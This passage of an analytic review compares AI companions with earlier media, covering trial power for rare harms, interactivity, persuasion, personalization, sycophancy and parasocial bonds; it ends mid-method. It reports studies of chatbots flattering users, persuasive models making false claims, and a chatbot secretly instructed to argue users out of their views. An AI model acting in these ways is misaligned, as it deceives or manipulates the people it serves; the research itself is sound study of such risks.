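people per group = 15.7 / d²

A trial would need 157,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.01 SD (d = 0.01). With 1,000 in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.125 SD or more. About ten people in the smaller trial's companion group would be much worse off, but the average would not show it.

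The harm done by an average rise in loneliness of 0.01 SD depends on how the rise is distributed. Suppose again that 5% of non-users are lonely enough to need help. If every user's loneliness rose by 0.01 SD, about 10,000 more people in every ten million would need help. If instead 1% of users, chosen at random, became a full SD lonelier, the average rise would be the same, but about 21,000 more would need help.

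Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. If companions made 10% of users better by one SD and another 10% worse by one SD, the average would not change. But scores would be more spread out, with an SD about 10% larger than in the comparison group. A trial with roughly 1,000 people per group could detect that difference, and researchers could look for it in trials they have already run. This method would not help with the 1% example, where the SD would grow by only half a percent.

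For outcomes such as suicide attempts or psychosis, the numbers are even less favorable. Suppose an outcome affects 5 in 100,000 people without companions over the length of a trial, and 10 in 100,000 with them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, the required size is about

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which gives about 470,000 people per group. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If the risks were 5 and 10 per 100,000 a year and the trial lasted a month, they would need more than five million people per group.

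A small trial without any severe cases is therefore very weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 companion users suffered the outcome, the true risk could still be as high as about 300 per 100,000, which is 60 times the risk without companions in this example. Trials may also exclude people with serious mental illness to protect them, although they may be most at risk.

A trial could be much smaller if researchers knew who was susceptible. Suppose the 1% who get much worse all belong to a recognizable tenth of users, such as people with a history of psychosis. Within that tenth, one person in ten gets worse by an SD, so the average change is 0.1 SD. A trial restricted to them would need about 1,600 people per group instead of 157,000. The obstacle would then be ethical, because the researchers would be assigning vulnerable people to something they suspected was harmful.

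### A claim that trials cannot test

Skeptics can object that no trial could refute this view. If a trial finds no average effect, supporters can reply that too few users were harmed for it to detect. If a larger trial also finds nothing, they can say the harmed group is even smaller. Supporters of the General Aggression Model have defended their theory in a similar way.

Registries and case-control studies can still examine harms that are far too rare for a trial, because they start from people who have already suffered the outcome. If people with a first episode of psychosis had used companions no more than similar people without it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that companions commonly trigger psychosis.

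Ordinary surveys can already test some versions of this view. One version holds that companionship use is associated with worse well-being mainly among isolated people, but the Character.AI study did not support it. Supporters could accept that result and look for a different vulnerable group, but each new group would need its own test.

Even if a few users are seriously harmed, AI companions might not differ in kind from earlier media. Researchers designed the differential susceptibility model for television and games, which also had unusually susceptible users. To show that companions are different, researchers would have to find that companions harm a larger share of vulnerable people than older media do, or harm them more seriously. They cannot yet make that comparison because there is no reliable rate of harm for companions.

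## Does a medium that replies have larger effects?

Many arguments that companions are a new kind of medium depend on the fact that they reply. Researchers once made a similar argument about video games compared with television. Players control the violence and win points for it, so the General Aggression Model predicts that playing a violent game affects people more than watching one. Experiments on games gave mixed support to this prediction. Experiments with chatbots more strongly support the idea that interacting with a medium increases its effects, but people who chatted also saw different and usually more material than people who didn't.

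### Playing a violent game or watching it

The earliest experiments found no difference between playing and watching. *The Moderating Role of Media Interactivity* (Lin, 2011) describes two from 1987. In one, children aged four to six spent six minutes playing Space Invaders, watching it or watching a Road Runner cartoon, and the three groups were about equally aggressive. In the other, 137 schoolchildren played or watched violent or nonviolent games, and neither playing nor violence made a difference. Lin attributes some of the early null results to poor matching, since a cartoon differs from a space game in many ways besides interactivity. That cannot explain the second result, because those children played and watched the same games.

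*Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video Games* (Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken, 2008) was the first study to find a difference, though it was small. The researchers randomly assigned 57 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 to play the fighting game Tekken, watch one of the Tekken players, or play the nonviolent Crash Bandicoot for 15 minutes. The children then had a free play session at school. At the end of the day, participating classmates named those who had hit, teased or frightened someone, and the researchers counted only acts that the classmates thought were deliberately hostile. Boys who had played Tekken were more aggressive than boys who had watched it. Among girls, the activity made no significant difference.

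The result for boys comes from eight who played and ten who watched. It is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.7, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that meta-analyses of violent games usually find. In groups this small, a significant result probably overstates the true effect. About a third of the children knew the study was about violent games and aggression.

The study doesn't show that violence was responsible either. Boys who played Tekken were not significantly more aggressive than boys who played Crash Bandicoot, so perhaps playing any game winds boys up more than watching one. To find out whether playing strengthens the effect of violence in particular, researchers need a fourth group that watches the nonviolent game. They can then calculate

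extra effect = (violent played − violent watched) − (nonviolent played − nonviolent watched)

Polman and colleagues acknowledge that this group would have helped, but they had too few children to add it.

*Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012) reports an experiment with 102 male students. One group played a violent game, another watched a recording of someone playing it, and a third watched comparable scenes from a film. Aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and physiological arousal increased more in the players than in either group of watchers. But these are short-term responses, not aggressive behavior, and no group played or watched a nonviolent game.

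Lin added the missing groups in an experiment with 169 male students. Those who played the violent game reported more aggressive feelings and had higher blood pressure than those who watched a recording of it. But playing raised both measures on average across the violent and nonviolent games, so the effort and excitement of playing may explain some of the difference. A test of automatic associations gave clearer evidence that playing amplifies the effect of content. Compared with watchers, players of the violent game associated themselves more with aggressive ideas, and players of the nonviolent game associated themselves more with peaceful ones. This change in self-image did not explain the rise in aggressive feelings.

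If being able to act inside a violent scene strengthens its effect, virtual reality should strengthen it further. *Violent Virtual Video Games and Hostile Thoughts* (Tamborini, Eastin and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 182 students in pairs. One student played the shooter Duke Nukem 3D, either in a virtual reality headset or on an ordinary computer. The other watched either a live feed of that session or a recording of a snowboarding game. Each student then had four minutes to write down whatever came to mind, and the researchers counted the hostile words.

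Students who watched the shooter game listed an average of 3.50 hostile thoughts, compared with 2.89 for those who played it on a computer and 3.28 for those who played it in virtual reality. These averages did not differ significantly from one another, but all were well above the 0.61 for the snowboarding game. If each group had about 45 students, playing on a computer is unlikely to have added much more than 0.2 SD to the effect of watching. Players felt more immersed than watchers, but immersion did not predict hostile thoughts.

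The study has its own weaknesses. Players did not feel more immersed with the headset than with an ordinary screen, so the study was a weak test of virtual reality. The count of hostile words included references to destruction and injury, so students may have scored highly just for describing the game. The researchers also measured aggressive behavior by asking students to rate a research assistant who supposedly wanted a paid job. They found no difference between the groups, but nearly everyone rated the assistant highly, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

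Meta-analyses conflict on whether violent games have larger effects than other violent media. Lin cites one from 2007 in which the average effect was 0.30 for violent games and 0.17 for other violent media. Polman and colleagues cite averages with the opposite pattern, 0.31 for violent television and 0.26 for even the better studies of games. Neither comparison isolates the effect of interactivity, because studies of games and television also differ in their participants, measures and probably publication bias. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that playing can briefly raise arousal and aggressive feelings more than watching does. But the evidence that playing leads to more aggressive behavior than watching comes mainly from 18 Dutch boys.

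### Conversation or a fixed text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a much larger scale, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. Instead of having this discussion, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the models.

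Conversation was more persuasive than the fixed message. It moved opinion 2.94 points further with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). This implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Smaller studies had not found this advantage, but a larger experiment is better able to detect a gap of three points.

A month after the conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial persuasive effect remained, or roughly four points. That effect is the difference between people who had the conversation and people whom nobody had tried to persuade, so it doesn't show whether conversation was still more persuasive than the fixed message.

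The two formats also differed in how much they gave people to read. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, though participants could stop after two turns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for all of the advantage that GPT-4o's conversations had over its messages.

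The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, so the number of claims may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model. The figure of 0.30 also comes from comparing different kinds of conversation, so it may not apply to the difference between a conversation and a text. Many of the claims were wrong, and the most persuasive models and strategies tended to be less accurate. Inaccuracy did not seem to be what made them persuasive, since telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

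More recent work also suggests that the amount of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, even after the humans had practiced against it. The coached humans matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Both sides could reply throughout, so the ability to reply cannot explain the AI's advantage. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

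*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. AI and humans were about equally persuasive (a standardized difference of 0.02), and the gap did not differ significantly between conversations and single messages. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of replying, because the gap would also stay the same if conversation made both more persuasive by the same amount.

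A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind about housing policy is also very different from a companion. Companions may influence their users less, because they aren't instructed to persuade them, or more, because their users talk to them for longer. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion outside a paid survey, but many companion users already choose to chat for hours.

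### Companions, YouTube and loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few direct comparisons between a companion and an older medium. The first two of the working paper's six studies looked for signs that people use companions because they are lonely. Users mentioned loneliness in about 5% of 3,201 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot. They also mentioned it in 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave higher ratings, but this can't show that the apps relieved it.

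In the third study, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
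| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did, and better than YouTube. They base this on tests within each group, in which loneliness fell significantly after using the companion (d = 0.25) but not quite significantly after watching YouTube (d = 0.11, p = 0.064). Those tests do not establish a difference between the two. The companion's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8, so this experiment alone does not rule out that the two were equally effective.

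By the same calculation, YouTube did better than doing nothing by about 8 points (interval 3 to 13). The people who did nothing had to sit alone for 15 minutes without any device, which made them lonelier, so most of the chatbot's advantage over doing nothing could come from having something to do.

The samples were also heavily selected. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results were similar when they kept those who had misunderstood one confusing question. In the group whose chatbot posed as a person, the analysis included only the 37% who believed they were talking to one. These people may have had better conversations than the rest, so their larger improvement doesn't show that believing the partner is human helps.

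Later work supports the ranking of companions above YouTube. The journal version, also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the benefit. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves self-disclosure, or YouTube, which provides distraction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that meta-analyses have found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness. This is weaker support because the earlier trials tested different people in different circumstances.

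In the working paper's fourth study, 314 people completed a week of talking to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell after each day's chat, on average from 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20). But it also declined over the week in the group without a chatbot, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to the daily check-ins. The study therefore shows that the companion gave repeated short-term relief, but not that it made people less lonely in general. The abstract's wording changed accordingly, from "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" in the working paper to "momentary reductions" in the journal version.

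Using a chatbot for longer may not bring lasting relief from loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students' mood was better after chatting with a supportive chatbot than after writing a one-sentence diary entry, but the chatbot did not make them less lonely.

The fifth study is the most informative about the effect of replies. It randomly assigned 1,381 people to a caring companion, a formal assistant, or a limited chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three were based on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot. Since all three replied, a reply alone is not enough to relieve much loneliness, and what the chatbot says also matters.

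De Freitas and colleagues think the companion reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, meaning that it seemed to respond to them with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, companion users averaged 71, compared with 25 for users of the assistant and 12 for users of the limited chatbot. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more of the fall in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. But the researchers did not vary feeling heard on its own, and they measured it after the chat, so people whose mood had improved for some other reason may have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

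In the sixth study, 713 people rated their loneliness only after their chat, as a check on whether being asked beforehand had influenced the results. Those who had used the companion were 0.40 SD less lonely than those who had used the limited chatbot. This difference is larger than most of the media effects in research on violent games, but it was measured immediately after use, and some of it may come from the frustration of spending 15 minutes with a chatbot that refuses most requests. Together the studies are good evidence that a caring companion can relieve loneliness for a short time. They are weaker evidence that it relieves loneliness much better than a video does, and they don't show how much of the relief comes from getting a reply.

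### Reading someone else's conversation

Besides replying, a chatbot gives each user different material, and usually more of it. In the persuasion experiments, participants got answers to their own objections, but they also spent longer on the issue and had to put their views into words. Any of these could change someone's mind. The comparison with YouTube is even less controlled, because participants chose their own videos, which may have had nothing to do with loneliness or their lives.

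Researchers can separate replying from the amount and wording of the material with a yoked control, in which one person receives exactly what another person's conversation produced. Suppose a woman discusses rent control with a chatbot, and a man then reads the whole conversation at the same pace. Both see the same words, but only she gets replies to what she has written. If a third group reads a short text, the advantage of conversation divides into two parts:

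conversation − short text = (transcript − short text) + (conversation − transcript)

Suppose the short text moves opinion by 7 points, the transcript by 9 and the conversation by 10. Two of the three extra points then come from the additional material, and one comes from taking part. If opinions have an SD of 20 points, that one point is 0.05 SD, and detecting it would require about 6,300 people in each group.

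Taking part still differs from reading in more than one way. The chatbot answered the woman's objections, which the man may not share, and she wrote messages while he only read. Researchers could reduce the first difference by pairing people who start with the same opinion for the same reasons, and the second by asking readers to write down their reactions as they go.

Some of the old game experiments were better designed in this respect than the comparison between a nine-minute chat and a 200-word message. In the experiments by Polman and colleagues and by Tamborini and colleagues, those who watched the violent game saw another participant play it live, which in effect made them yoked controls. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) partly controls for content with chatbots by comparing conversations about a dilemma with a fixed passage on the same dilemma, which a language model wrote to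 cover overlapping content. Because the passage is the same for every reader, it can still differ in length and detail from any one participant's conversation.

A yoked control, in which participants read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, would also test whether feeling heard explains the relief from loneliness. The readers would see the same sympathetic words, but not in response to anything they had said. If their loneliness fell as much as that of the people who had the conversations, the companion would be working much as a comforting novel or film might. If it barely fell, the relief would depend on taking part, which a novel or film does not allow.

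## Does fitting the content to the user enlarge the effect?

A companion can reply to everything a user writes and still treat all its users alike. Personalization means fitting the content to each user, and researchers have tested three forms of it: a game character made to look like the player, a chatbot given facts about the user, and a chatbot that agrees with the user's opinions. An experiment on look-alike characters does not show that they make violent games more harmful, although it seemed to. Personal facts make AI only slightly more persuasive. Agreement has clearer effects, although they are small when researchers compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one.

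### A game character that looks like the player

Fischer, Kastenmüller and Greitemeyer (2009), in *Media violence and the self*, tested whether players become more aggressive when they fight as a character that resembles them. They randomly assigned students at a German university to a boxing or a bowling game on the Nintendo Wii. In each game, some students first designed a character to resemble themselves, and the others used a default figure. After 25 minutes of play, the students poured a portion of hot sauce for a stranger to eat, as a test of aggression. The analysis covered 75 students.

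| Game | Character | Students | Average sauce (grams) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Own | 19 | 12.92 | 15.04 |
| Boxing | Default | 19 | 8.84 | 4.70 |
| Bowling | Own | 19 | 5.32 | 3.52 |
| Bowling | Default | 18 | 5.92 | 3.42 |

Fischer and colleagues concluded that personalized characters increase the effect of violent games on aggression. Their main test compared the students who boxed as themselves with the other three groups combined, and gave t = 2.83. The t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and here it must reach about 2 to be significant. But two of those three groups had been bowling, so the test mixes the effect of the character with the effect of the game. If designing a character had made no difference, and both boxing groups had poured the boxing average of 10.88 grams, the same test would still have given a t of about 1.6.

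A fairer test compares the two boxing groups with each other. Fischer and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the next two results are not theirs but a recalculation from the figures in the table. The same method reproduces their 2.83. For own against default character in the boxing game,

d = (12.92 − 8.84) / 11.14 ≈ 0.37, with t ≈ 1.1

The claim that personalization enlarges the effect of violence also requires the character to matter more in boxing than in bowling. That interaction is

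(12.92 − 8.84) − (5.32 − 5.92) = 4.68 grams, with t ≈ 1.2

Neither result is significant, so the study does not show that personalization enlarged the violent game's effect. It doesn't rule this out either, because a study with 19 people per group can reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.9 or more. Detecting d = 0.37 would take about 115 people per group. The amounts also varied more than three times as much among students who boxed as themselves as in any other group, so a few very large portions probably explain much of their higher average.

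One result does favor the theory. Students who boxed as themselves reported feeling more awake, strong and active than those who boxed as the default figure (3.31 against 2.87 on a five-point scale). The difference is significant when recalculated in the same way (t ≈ 2.5).

In a master's thesis, *Avatar Identification*, Organ (2009) tested a closer likeness between player and character. Thirty students played a shooter game for 20 minutes as a soldier who had their own face, a blend of their face and a stranger's, or the face of someone of a different sex and race. They then imagined a stranger bumping into them and cursing, and rated statements such as "If this person hit me, I'd hit back". The likeness did not significantly affect their answers or how strongly they identified with the soldier.

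However, only three of the ten students who played with their own face recognized it. Organ had made the soldier invulnerable because the game was too hard for beginners, so the players rarely took cover, which was when the soldier's face came into view.

In both experiments the character represented the player, whereas a user who designs a companion's face is designing a partner. Even a solid result for characters that look like the player would therefore be weak evidence about companions.

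### A chatbot that knows facts about the user

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would move toward its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who did not have them.

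That figure combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no facts to six. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than the human opponent, so the contribution of the facts is

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

or 48.7% higher odds. The original article described this difference as significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed that result to a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the 81.2% as the gain from personalization, and as part of a consensus that personalization is decisive.

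Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization on a far larger scale in experiments on political persuasion. They tried three methods: giving the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, training the model on earlier conversations together with personal details such as age and party, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization added about a twentieth. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

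The two sets of results look very different, but they are compatible. A standard formula converts an odds ratio into a standardized difference:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

This gives d ≈ 0.22 for the corrected debate result, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.45. If opinions have an SD of 20 points, the gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 SD, which lies inside that interval. The smaller study may have overestimated a very small effect.

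Facts about the participants may also have been more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues assigned participants a side at random, so what people wrote revealed little about their real opinions. In the larger experiments, people discussed an issue without having to defend an assigned side, so a model with no profile could learn about them from the conversation. If this explains the difference, stored facts should matter less as a conversation goes on.

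Other tests also give mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages were no more effective than a well-written generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A companion with an outdated or mistaken memory of its user might therefore have less influence than one with no memory.

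Experiments like these also exaggerate how much persuasion happens in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot platform for four weeks to get used to it, then for another eight. During those eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had little effect mainly because the subject seldom came up, and knowing more about a user would not change that.

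A companion whose user confides in it for months may learn much more than six facts from a questionnaire. These persuasion experiments did not test that kind of knowledge, though in the UK trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference.

### A chatbot that agrees with the user

If two sisters quarrel and each describes the quarrel to the same sycophantic chatbot, it will tell each of them that she was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

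*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior.

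After the live conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The gaps were larger for the imagined disputes, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points for willingness to repair. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute.

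These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap of 1.03 points could come from agreement making people more self-righteous, disapproval making them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues reasonably explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, but without a neutral comparison we can't tell how much of the gap comes from sycophancy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with the problem by adding a second step that stripped approving language from a chatbot's replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologize, but the result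 suggests that disapproval produced part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They also came closer to seeing the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice (d = 0.19). They did not spend less time with other people and were no less intellectually humble.

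The d of 0.20 comes from a randomized trial and is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, a little above the long-term associations for violent games. But Ibrahim and colleagues classed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, and they chose conversation topics in which uncritical support could do harm, so everyday conversations might have smaller effects. The shift toward AI for advice was not significantly larger among people with weaker social networks, which counts against the idea that agreement mainly affects isolated users.

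### When agreement does not push people apart

If the feedback-loop argument is right, sycophancy will push people with opposite views further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 US adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest in stocks or how much money to share with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either had no chat or chatted for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

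The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together than no chat did. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this convergence, but it did not push people significantly further apart than no chat did. In a survey of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive choices apart.

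Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. People's choices became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and they converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments. People may also discount flattery they expect, which fits the finding that choices converged less among those who used AI less than weekly and so had less practice at spotting flattery.

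That explanation may not carry over to companions. A chatbot can give an investor new information about shares, but nearly all its information about a quarrel between sisters comes from one of them. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions. Four minutes is also too short to test a feedback loop that builds over weeks.

The comparison with no chat also helps explain a disagreement about political attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Rathje and colleagues as evidence that one conversation with sycophantic AI makes political views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect in that study, and that only models made explicitly sycophantic or challenging sometimes shifted people's views. An experiment with exaggerated sycophancy can show what sycophancy is able to do, but we can't infer the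 effects of ordinary chatbots from it.

It is also unclear whether users want more agreement than they already get. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as current models offer and are put off by more.

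### Does memory matter because it increases agreement?

The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot affects users more by agreeing with them than by storing facts about them. Ibrahim and colleagues erased their chatbot's memory after every conversation, and it still affected people over three weeks. But the comparison is rough, because the experiments on stored facts measured political opinions and this one measured people's feelings about their relationships.

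Stored facts could still matter indirectly, by making a chatbot more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They had five models give advice on personal disputes, with and without a profile summarizing what a student had revealed. The profile increased undue agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

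Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite undue agreement. Putting the user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Models may therefore become more agreeable after any personal conversation, not only when they have information about the current user.

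An increase of this size would probably have little effect on the average user. Suppose that the sycophantic chatbot in the three-week experiment agreed inappropriately 50 percentage points more often than the neutral one, and that the loss of satisfaction grows in proportion. A profile that added 7 points would then lower satisfaction by

0.20 × 7 / 50 ≈ 0.03 SD

The effect could be larger with a model that responds as strongly to profiles as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, or for a user whose delusion the chatbot should challenge.

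Agreement is not unique to AI either. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person, it influenced their judgment of a dispute about as much as when they thought it came from an AI. But the 11 chatbot models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, although the human replies were crowdsourced, and a user's friends might agree more often than strangers. Television can also flatter its audience, but a program shows every viewer the same thing, so it can't tell each of two sisters that she was right about their quarrel, as a chatbot can.

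## Does a bond with the companion enlarge its effects?

People grew attached to television characters long before AI companions existed. Attachment to a companion may be an effect in its own right, as when someone grieves because an app has shut down. It may also enlarge other effects, so that the same messages have more influence on a user who loves the companion than on one who feels nothing for it. A large trial shows that a warm chatbot makes people more attached than a cold one does. There is much less evidence that attachment enlarges other effects, either for companions or for television.

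### Bonds with television characters and influencers

Horton and Wohl wrote about viewers' one-sided bonds with media figures in 1956. Researchers have since distinguished parasocial interaction, the feeling of contact during a program, from a parasocial relationship, which continues between programs. This research shows how a bond with a media figure can affect people when the figure never replies, whether or not "parasocial" is the right word for chatbots.

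Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, combined four decades of studies in a meta-analysis (k = 120). Stronger parasocial relationships correlated strongly with more persuasion, as we would expect if a bond made a media figure's message more convincing. But they also correlated strongly with how similar people felt to the media figure, and people may find someone like themselves convincing with or without a bond.

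The meta-analysis found no significant link between parasocial relationships and deficits in people's social lives. Tukachinsky and colleagues therefore see these bonds as an extension of ordinary relationships rather than a substitute for them. The pattern may be similar for companions, since the most attached users in Sahandi and Banks's survey were the least lonely.

Influencers resemble companions more than soap opera characters do, because they tell their followers about their private lives and sometimes answer comments. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) combined 17 studies of people's bonds with influencers. Stronger engagement was correlated with positive outcomes, such as life satisfaction (r = 0.38, confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55), but also with negative ones, such as addictive use of social media (r = 0.24,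 confidence interval 0.08 to 0.38).

Both correlations are several times larger than the long-term associations for violent games, but the evidence behind them is weaker. Fourteen of the 17 studies were surveys that measured everything at one time, and only one was an experiment. Happy people may enjoy influencers more, and heavy users may have more chances to bond and to lose control of their use. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which by itself would link bonding to both good and bad outcomes.

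Across all outcomes, the feeling of contact during use had a much stronger association (r = 0.56) than the lasting relationship did (r = 0.22). If that difference is real, what happens while someone is using a medium may matter more than the bond that lasts afterward. But the studies of contact and the studies of relationships also differed in other ways, including the outcomes they measured.

Research designs have improved slowly. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (2024), reviewed 281 studies published from 2016 to 2020. About 59% used surveys and 25% were experiments, a slightly higher share than in the previous 60 years. The main gaps they list include long-term effects and comparisons between media, the two topics on which we most need evidence to compare companions with earlier media.

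### A trial that varied a chatbot's warmth

Researchers can assign people to a chatbot whose behavior invites attachment, though they can't assign the attachment itself. Kirk and colleagues did this in two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

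The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of paired replies to the same message, one that seeks a relationship and one that avoids it. From these they trained a list of numbers, v, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations at one of the middle layers:

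new activations = old activations + λ × v

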